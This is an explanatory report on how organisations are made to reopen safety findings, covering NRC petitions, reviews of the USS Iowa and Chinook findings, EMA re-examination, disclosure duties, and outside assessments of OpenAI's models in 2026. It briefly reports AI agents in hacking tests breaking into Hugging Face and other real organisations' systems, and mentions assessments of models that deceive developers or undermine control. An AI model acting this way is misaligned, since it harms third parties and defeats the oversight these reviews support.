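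The staff reviewed 387 decisions and listed 142, including some that had denied the petition but where the NRC had taken, or was already taking, some action on the issue. In its *Memorandum and Order*, the NRC Licensing Board objected that this was not what it had asked for. Only two of the 387 decisions had granted a petition in whole. In one, from 1990, the NRC had merely told the operator of California's Diablo Canyon plant to report how it was complying with a court ruling on antitrust issues. The board said that many of the 142 actions, if not most, were plainly not substantive, and it ordered the staff to submit a corrected list.

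The 35 percent figure comes from the nuclear industry, not the NRC's staff. Ellen Ginsberg, general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, presented it to the Commission on February 8, 2018, in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (Ginsberg, 2018). The agenda in the NRC's *Discussion of Potential Changes to the 10 CFR 2.206 Enforcement Petition Process* (2018) lists her among the outside speakers and puts the NRC's staff on a separate panel.

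Ginsberg counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 at least in part, denied 51 but took some action, and denied the other 266. She described the first two groups as petitions that led to "new" action but, according to her footnote, she included petitions if the staff took some action that addressed or resolved the subject. Some of that action may not have been new, since she said that petitions often duplicated work already under way.

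| What counts as success | Count | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition granted in whole, 1975 to 2012 | 2 of 387 | 0.5% | NRC Licensing Board |
| Petition granted at least in part, 1975 to 2018 | 95 of 412 | 23% | Ginsberg |
| Petition granted in part, or denied with some action, 1975 to 2018 | 146 of 412 | 35% | Ginsberg |
| The same, including action already taken, 1975 to 2012 | 142 of 387 | 37% | NRC Licensing Board |
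| NRC order issued, petitions filed in fiscal 2013 to 2016 | 0 of 38 | 0% | NRC OIG |

Under similar definitions of success, the success rate was 37 percent in the 2012 count and 35 percent in the 2018 count. The gap between 0.5 and 35 percent therefore comes almost entirely from different definitions of success.

Both counts also seem to leave out petitions that the NRC turned away before making a formal decision. The 2012 total counts decisions, and the 2018 total is only 25 higher, although the inspector general found that 38 petitions were filed in just four of the years between. Ginsberg described her figure as a share of petitions "filed", but it is probably a share of petitions decided. If the petitions turned away seldom led to action, the rate for all petitions is below 35 percent.

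Counting only petitions granted in whole as successes is too strict, because a petitioner who asks the NRC to shut down a plant may instead get a dangerous fault repaired, which is an important result. Ginsberg was right that refusing the most extreme remedy does not prove the procedure ineffective. Counting any action as a success is too generous, because a request for a report can qualify. None of the counts measures how often the NRC changed its mind about an earlier safety finding.

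### Why a low rate does not prove resistance

An organisation can refuse most requests because most of them are weak. Its success rate depends on three things:

*G* = *mv* + (1 − *m*)*w*

where *G* is the share of requests it grants, *m* is the share that have merit, *v* is the share of those with merit that it grants, and *w* is the share of those without merit that it grants by mistake.

The share of requests an agency grants does not by itself measure how well it identifies those with merit. Suppose that 5 percent of the requests to one agency have merit, and that it grants all of these and no others. Its success rate is 5 percent. If half the requests to a second agency have merit and it grants a tenth of these and no others, its rate is also 5 percent, even though it has refused 90 percent of the requests with merit. If 40 percent of the requests to a third agency have merit and it grants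 half of these and no others, its rate is 20 percent, higher than the first agency's, even though it has refused half of the requests with merit.

An agency's behaviour also affects which requests it receives. If its inspectors find and fix the obvious problems, petitioners will mostly raise problems that are doubtful or already being addressed. Strong complaints may also go through other channels. The NRC has separate procedures for allegations of wrongdoing and for employees who dissent, and the petition counts cover neither. People with good evidence may also not bother to petition an agency that they expect to refuse. An agency's resistance can therefore weaken the petitions it receives, which makes its refusals look more reasonable.

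### Evidence that would show resistance

One way to test for resistance is to have qualified people score old requests again without knowing how the agency decided them. They would see only the information available at the time and judge each request against the same admission rule. The sample should include requests the agency granted, so that the reviewers cannot assume every request failed.

Researchers would also need to measure the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 10 of 200 refused requests deserved acceptance. If the reviewers recognise nine of these but also wrongly approve 19 of the other 190, they will report 28 bad refusals instead of 10. Adding some requests with a known fatal flaw would show how often the reviewers wrongly approve requests.

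Small samples also make it hard to estimate how often refusals are wrong. If reviewers examined 38 refusals, the same number as the petitions in the NRC audit, and judged four of them wrong, the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24 percent, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

Researchers could also test whether the outcome depends on who decides. If an agency assigned petitions at random, some to the office that made the finding and others to people with no stake in it, the two groups should receive equally strong petitions on average. If the original office then granted 10 of 200 and the others granted 24 of 200, the difference would probably be due to who decided, because chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The gap would not show which group was right, since the newcomers might be too easily persuaded. Blind scoring of the same petitions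 could help settle that.

The NRC's existing review boards do not provide this comparison. Some include people who worked on the original issue and others don't, but managers choose the members and may have more trouble finding impartial experts for the hardest petitions. A randomised trial would be slow unless several agencies pooled their cases, because the NRC received fewer than ten petitions a year in the period the auditors examined and would need about 40 years to collect 400.

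An easier check would use the NRC's existing files on the 51 petitions it denied while taking some action. Researchers could compare the date of each petition with the date staff began work on the problem. If the work usually began before the petition, the agency was finding these problems by itself. If it usually began soon after the petition, the petitions were probably prompting action even though the NRC officially denied them.

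## Independent re-review

*Independent re-review* is the re-examination of a finding by people who did not make it and are not controlled by those who did. It is usually easy to find out whether the reviewers made the finding, but harder to judge whether they are controlled, because an organisation can bring in outsiders and still decide which files they read and what they publish.

### What independence consists of

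Seven questions help to show how much control an organisation has kept over a review.

| Question | How the organisation can keep control |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | It picks people who tend to agree with it, or vetoes those who don't |
| Who pays them? | It pays reviewers who hope for more work |
| Who sets the scope? | It leaves the doubtful finding out of the questions |
| What may they see? | It withholds files or provides only summaries |
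| Whom may they interview? | It selects the staff or sits in on the conversations |
| Who controls publication? | It removes evidence from the report or delays it |
| Must the organisation answer? | It thanks the reviewers and changes nothing |

A single weakness can make an otherwise strong review ineffective. Suppose a finding contains a serious error, and there is a 50 percent chance that the error falls within the review's scope, an 80 percent chance that the reviewers then get the evidence they need, a 75 percent chance that they recognise the error, and a 90 percent chance that they can publish it. The chance that the public learns of the error is 27 percent (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90). Reviewers who always recognised the error would raise this only to 36 percent, while a scope that covered every error would raise it to 54 percent. An organisation can therefore hire the best experts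 in the field and still keep the chance of exposure low by narrowing the scope of their review.

Some control over a re-review is legitimate. A hospital has to protect its patients' records, and a company may be the only one willing to pay for a review of its product. The control is a problem if the organisation can use it to protect the original finding.

In each of the next two cases, outsiders helped overturn a finding that blamed dead servicemen for a disaster. This section includes both cases because they ended in reversal, so they can show how a reversal happens but not how often independent reviewers achieve one.

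### The explosion on USS Iowa

On April 19, 1989, sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa* were loading a 16-inch gun when the propellant exploded, killing 47 of them. The crew used a mechanical rammer to push a shell into the barrel and then bags of propellant behind it. The propellant exploded before they closed the gun.

In September 1989, the US Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, the sailor in charge of the gun, had most probably caused the explosion aboard the USS Iowa on purpose. Hartwig had named a shipmate as beneficiary of his life insurance. FBI analysts, working largely from material the Navy had given them, concluded that he had killed himself. Navy technicians found traces of foreign material on the shell and took them for the remains of a detonator. Navy investigators also thought they could rule out an accident, because tests had led them to judge the propellant stable.

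Some members of Congress doubted this, and two committees arranged reviews by groups the Navy had not chosen. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked the GAO to examine the Navy's investigation, and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapon components for the Department of Energy, did the technical work. The House Armed Services Committee asked the American Psychological Association to examine the FBI's analysis, and most of the panel it assembled thought the FBI had been more certain than its evidence allowed.

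Sandia's scientists found that lubricants, cleaning fluids and seawater, all normally present in a gun turret, could account for the foreign material without a detonator.

Sandia also studied the rammer, which had pushed the propellant bags about two feet too far and squeezed them against the shell. The manufacturer had added loose propellant pellets to one end of each bag to bring it up to weight, and the number varied from bag to bag. Sandia found that bags with few loose pellets were more dangerous, because each pellet took more of the impact and was more likely to break and ignite. The Navy had not taken this into account.

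At Sandia's request, the Navy tested the idea at full scale by repeatedly dropping stacks of propellant bags under a heavy weight. The bags exploded on the eighteenth drop, on May 24, 1990. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation.

The Navy still took almost 17 months to change its finding. On October 17, 1991, Admiral Frank Kelso, its most senior officer, said there was no clear and convincing proof that Hartwig had caused the explosion, and apologised to his family. The finding had stood for just over two years. Kelso did not accept Sandia's explanation either, and said the Navy could not determine the cause.

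Sandia had shown that an accident was possible, which is much easier than showing that one happened. But this was enough to undermine the case against Hartwig, because that case depended heavily on ruling out an accident.

After the test, the Navy also had little to gain by continuing to defend its finding. Sandia was reporting to Congress, so the Navy could not have kept the test explosion quiet. Before the test, the Navy had been defending one interpretation of ambiguous evidence against another, which an organisation can do for years.

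### The Chinook crash on the Mull of Kintyre

For 16 years, the Royal Air Force (RAF) defended its finding on the crash of one of its Chinook helicopters. On June 2, 1994, the helicopter was flying from Northern Ireland to Scotland when it hit a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, killing all 29 people on board, including many of Britain's senior intelligence specialists on Northern Ireland. It carried no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, so nobody could establish what the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been doing in the last seconds.

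A three-man RAF board of inquiry thought the pilots had probably chosen the wrong rate of climb, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers, Air Vice-Marshal John Day and Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten, reviewed the board's work and concluded in 1995 that both pilots had been grossly negligent, because they had flown fast and low towards high ground in bad weather. But RAF rules allowed officers to find dead aircrew negligent only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

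In 1996, after a public inquiry, a Scottish judge could not determine the cause of the crash. In 2002 a House of Lords committee unanimously concluded that the two senior officers had not been justified in finding negligence. That summer the Ministry of Defence rejected this conclusion and kept the finding of negligence. It repeatedly said it would look again if somebody produced new evidence.

That condition suited the ministry because there were no recorders on board, so new evidence about the last seconds was unlikely to appear. The critics' best argument was that the existing evidence was too weak.

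In September 2010, after a change of government, Defence Secretary Liam Fox asked Lord Philip, a retired Scottish judge, to lead a review with three senior politicians from different parties. They examined whether the evidence could have met the RAF's own standard of proof and concluded that it could not. They did not try to determine what caused the crash. On July 13, 2011, Fox told Parliament that the ministry had set the finding aside, and he apologised to the pilots' families.

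The review took ten months. Its central conclusion was much the same as the Lords committee's nine years earlier, so better reasoning can't explain why the ministry finally gave way. The change of minister probably mattered more. Fox had no part in the original finding and had commissioned the review himself, which would have made it awkward to reject. The Lords committee was also independent of the RAF, but it had no minister ready to act on its conclusion.

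Like Kelso, Fox withdrew a finding without replacing it. The pilots may still have made a mistake. But checking whether the evidence met the organisation's own standard is far easier than explaining a crash that nobody saw, and a reviewer can finish that check even when the evidence is poor.

### Re-examination at the European Medicines Agency

Hartwig's family and the pilots' families depended on politicians taking an interest, whereas drug companies in the European Union have a right to a second review.

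The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on whether a drug should go on sale. A committee of experts from the member states writes the advice, called an opinion. For each drug, the committee appoints a *rapporteur* and usually a *co-rapporteur*, members who lead the detailed assessment. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from the same date to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to reconsider.

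EU law requires the committee to appoint a different rapporteur for the re-examination and, where necessary, a different co-rapporteur. The people who read the file most closely therefore have no earlier assessment to defend. But the same committee adopts the final opinion, so many of those who supported the first opinion also vote on the second. The company can ask the committee to consult a group of outside specialists, which brings in more people with no stake in the first opinion.

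The law limits the re-examination to points the company raises and to scientific data that were available when the committee adopted its first opinion, so the company cannot submit a new trial. The EMA's committee can therefore change its opinion only if it reads the same data differently or the company changes its request. Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, would not reopen the Chinook finding without new evidence.

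Two recent reversals seem to involve both. In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug, because it thought the modest benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended approval, but not for patients with two copies of a gene variant that greatly increases that risk. It also recommended refusing a similar drug, Kisunla, in March 2025, then recommended a restricted approval in July. The approvals covered a safer group of patients, so the original refusals were not necessarily wrong.

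Re-examination can also confirm the first opinion. In January 2024 the committee again recommended against renewing the approval of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Three prominent cases aren't enough to estimate a reversal rate. A useful estimate would count drugs that the committee approved as originally proposed separately from those it approved for fewer patients, because only in the first group is it clear that the new assessors disagreed with the original ones.

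The procedure is quick, but only the company can use it. A patient group that thinks the committee was wrong to recommend a drug cannot demand new rapporteurs. Re-examination therefore mostly corrects excessive caution, and unsafe approvals have to be discovered in some other way.

### Outside testers before November 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of the EMA's rules, so they have largely set the terms on which outsiders review them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives good reasons for outside testing, including protection against blind spots, but the company also kept a say in what the testers published.

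METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. In its post on the results, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of several participating developers, who approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI also has discretion over its own system cards. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said it reported outside testers' findings in them "where possible and relevant".

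None of this proves that OpenAI removed anything unfavourable. Its lawyers may have wanted only to protect trade secrets. But readers of an approved report usually can't tell whether the company removed unfavourable findings, so the need for approval makes even an accurate report less credible.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on site. They initially had two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

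The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators disclosed this weakness, which helps readers judge how far to trust the results, but with more time they could have checked more of the agents' work themselves.

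### The November 2026 agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, just after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House document agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). With no uniform rules for such work, evaluators described an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

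On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
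| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose the assessors. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for refusing somebody, but they are broad enough to exclude a capable critic, particularly one who used to work for a competitor.

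Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. The donations could raise concerns that Transluce would be too soft or too hard on OpenAI, though it has made the figures public.

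Goodfire's independence is less clear. The newsletter thezvi says Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which might reassure people who think it is too close to OpenAI. Its researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but advising a company's staff is different from checking the company's conclusions.

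#### Scope and access

OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but that won't help it find the worst problem if the problem is in another run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

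thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce comes closest to re-reviewing OpenAI's findings. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, records of past evaluation runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also read models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

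If Transluce wants more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so a refusal carries some risk to OpenAI's reputation.

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people to OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will receive code, data and training records, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable.

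That promise is valuable but hard to enforce. A document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding it without reading it.

#### Interviews and publication

Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones to authorise. If an employee who hasn't been authorised approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with doubts about a safety finding might reasonably prefer to stay silent.

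Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But if an employee knows about a problem that left no written record, Apollo can't tell the public what the problem is until OpenAI confirms it.

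OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information from their reports. Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, and both organisations can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's June evaluation, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

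The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to work around. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so Transluce might find a serious problem in such a model and be unable to warn anyone outside OpenAI.

Transluce could still warn the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes to the committee and to OpenAI's executives. The committee is a better judge than the staff whose tests are in question, and OpenAI would struggle to claim later that its leaders did not know about a problem. But Transluce cannot make OpenAI change a safety finding, and the House of Lords committee was in the same position in 2002.

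### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, although employees help reviewers find their blind spots. Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

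Apollo may have become less satisfied with the pilot since it was announced. In November, Apollo called it an ambitious first step, but in December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. The article quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

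OpenAI responded to the earlier criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data.

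OpenAI has real reasons for caution. Each additional person who can read its code or download a model could leak it, and employees might write less candidly on Slack if outsiders were reading. Employee-level access would also not settle who controls publication, since employees usually can't publish what they learn at work. Apollo and Transluce already have more freedom to publish than an employee would.

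The agreements also allow far more time than the arrangement after the Hugging Face attack, when three people worked for six days, or at most 18 person-days. Apollo's six people will put in about 500 person-days if they work full time for four months. But the extra time helps only with questions the assessors are allowed to ask, and OpenAI has not given them the access that Altman promised. "Some of the same resources" as a researcher describes the agreements fairly, but it is a much weaker commitment than "employee-like access".

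The shortfall would matter most if the assessors found nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI's tests are missing a serious kind of misbehaviour. If assessors would discover such a gap 80 percent of the time, and never report one that isn't there, a clean report lowers the chance to just under 5 percent. If narrow access means they would discover it only 27 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 15 percent. OpenAI could publicise either report in the same words. The assessors' right to describe their own limits is therefore useful, because it helps readers work out how much a clean report should reassure them.

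### Compulsory audits in Illinois

OpenAI accepted these terms voluntarily and could offer narrower ones next time. An Illinois law will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, so the developers it covers will not be able to avoid scrutiny simply by declining to invite outside reviewers.

A developer can still have a lot of control over a compulsory audit. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, and an AI developer that did the same could favour auditors who ask easier questions. An audit also doesn't necessarily reopen a safety finding. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test its procedures required without asking whether it drew the right conclusion from the scores.

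## Disclosure duties

A *disclosure duty* is an obligation to report an incident, a new result or a changed assessment to a regulator or the public. These reports can give outsiders evidence to support a request for review of an old safety finding. The organisation is also no longer free to stay silent when it learns something new, and if it hides an error, it may face a penalty as well as exposure.

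### What organisations may have to disclose

Some duties require an organisation to publish the tests, results and reasoning behind its original finding, which lets outsiders check the work. Stein-Perlman, for example, could show how much Google DeepMind's scoring method mattered because the company had published its scores. But these duties end once the organisation has published, so it need not say anything more if new evidence turns up.

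Other duties require an organisation to report incidents. A regulator learns from an incident report that something went wrong, but not what this implies for the safety finding. For example, a manufacturer can report that its heater caught fire and still insist that the heater is safe.

An organisation may also have to update an assessment when the evidence changes. This duty comes closest to compulsory reopening, but the organisation usually does the update itself and may decide that its conclusion still holds.

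Suppose an AI developer concludes in March that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, because the model failed all 50 evaluation runs. In June an engineer discovers that a broken tool had made success impossible. A duty to publish the basis for the conclusion would have let outsiders read about the 50 failures in March, but they would probably not have spotted the broken tool. A duty to report incidents would not apply in June, because the model has harmed nobody. Only a duty to update the assessment would require the developer to disclose that the evaluation was invalid.

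### Reporting dangerous products in the United States

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces one of the more developed disclosure duties. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products to report any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if the company has no proof and nobody has been hurt.

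A company must report "immediately", which the CPSC's regulations define as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The CPSC expects information to reach the responsible executive within five working days of reaching an employee who can understand its significance. The CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever the company would have learned by taking reasonable care, so leaving complaints unread is not a defence.

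Companies can report a product to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) while denying that it is defective. The law also restricts what the CPSC may publish from these reports, usually until it starts a formal case, the company agrees to a remedy, or the company consents to publication. Both rules make it easier for companies to report, because they can hand over the evidence without reversing their findings. But customers may keep using the product for months without knowing about the report.

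Peloton, an exercise equipment company, reported the danger of its Tread+ treadmill far too late, according to the CPSC. Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people and objects being pulled under the back of the machine. By the time it told the CPSC, in March 2021, it had received more than 150 such reports, including the death of a child and 13 injuries. In April the CPSC publicly warned families with small children to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". Less than three weeks later, it recalled the treadmill, and its chief executive said the company's first response had been a mistake.

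In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19.065 million. Of this, $16.025 million was for reporting late, and the rest was for distributing 38 of the treadmills after the recall.

In 2022 the maximum fine for a related series of violations rose to $17.15 million, which may not change a large company's decision very much. In the first section's example, admission was cheaper if the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. Adding the maximum fine to the $300 million cost of exposure lowers that threshold only to about 19 percent.

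Criminal liability may matter more than fines on the company, because it affects the people who make the decision. An executive who expects to retire before an error comes out can ignore such a fine, but not a prison sentence. In November 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of failing to report that the Gree dehumidifiers their company sold could catch fire.

These cases show what happens to companies that the CPSC catches, but not how many others never report or how many report on time because of the law.

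### Hospitals that told patients about their errors

The best evidence on whether admitting errors leads to more lawsuits comes from hospitals, particularly the University of Michigan Health System. In 2001 it began investigating possible errors itself and telling patients what it found. It apologised and offered compensation when its care had been at fault. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

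There was good reason to expect disclosure to increase claims against hospitals. Most patients injured by medical care never make a claim, and many don't know that an error caused their injury. *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert et al., 2007) modelled what would happen if hospitals told them, and predicted that disclosure would probably prompt more claims than it prevented.

In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) used 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 to compare the period before Michigan's disclosure programme with the period after the hospital fully introduced it in 2003.

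| Outcome | Before | After | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims each month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Lawsuits each month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Median years to resolve a claim | 1.36 | 0.95 | |
| Total liability costs | | | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.66) |

Lawsuits fell by about two-thirds and total liability costs by 59 percent. The fall in new claims is less certain, since its confidence interval runs from 5 to 56 percent.

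The study can't show that the programme caused any of this, because it had no comparison group. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan later in the period. If claims at similar hospitals had also fallen by 20 percent, the programme would account for a fall of only about 20 percent (1 − 0.64/0.80), instead of 36 percent. The hospital may also have become safer, perhaps because staff learned from the errors they were now discussing, and that would reduce claims even if honesty had no effect on patients' willingness to sue.

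Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later addressed part of this problem in *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, which compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and other outcomes did not change significantly. None of the four did worse on liability. So Michigan's large savings may not be typical, but the feared surge in claims did not occur in Massachusetts either.

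Other organisations should be cautious about relying on Michigan's experience. Michigan employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could settle a claim without persuading a separate insurer or a doctor with a different lawyer. It also usually dealt with one injured patient at a time. A manufacturer can't easily apologise early to each of thousands of claimants.

### AI rules in Europe, California and New York

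Of the main AI disclosure rules, only the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI clearly requires a developer to revisit an old safety assessment, and signing it is voluntary. The Code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, whereas regulators presume that signatories following the Code comply with the Act, as the research centre CSET explains.

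In the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their precautions work. They must also write a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, developers use the report to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and to list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers don't say what would change their minds.

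Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". The measure's examples include a change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and a development that casts doubt on the original tests. The broken tool in the earlier example would probably qualify. The signatory must finish the update within a reasonable time and include a log of what it changed and why. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

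The Code requires a developer to reopen its findings when their justification has been undermined, but the developer largely decides whether that has happened, and it can update the report without changing the conclusion. The full report goes to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never learn that a developer has changed its conclusion. Meta declined to sign the Code.

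Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office. An initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A developer that removes information for security or to protect trade secrets must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full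 version for five years.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

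If the developer learns more after reporting an incident, it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to request a review. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals.

The law's ban on false statements is more useful for old findings. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer honestly writes in January that a model can't help build a biological weapon and learns in June that it can. The January statement was lawful, and nothing in the ban clearly obliges the developer to correct it. But the developer would take a legal risk by repeating the claim in July. It is less clear whether leaving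 the January report on its website counts as making the statement again.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, it focuses on published safety plans and new incidents, and it does not clearly require developers to revise their assessments of models they have already released.

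### Four developers and one testing fault

In 2026 four AI developers had to decide what to say about the same problem. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, had accidentally given models internet access during exercises that should have been sealed off. In one exercise, it had also given a fictional target the name of a real company. Some models broke into real organisations' systems, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

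The developers learned of the breaches at almost the same time. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), however, Anthropic found its breaches itself after searching its test records, and then told Irregular on July 27.

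| Developer | How it learned | How the public learned | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 24 | Anthropic's post, July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | OpenAI's post, August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | Press report and company statement, August 5 or 6 | About a week |
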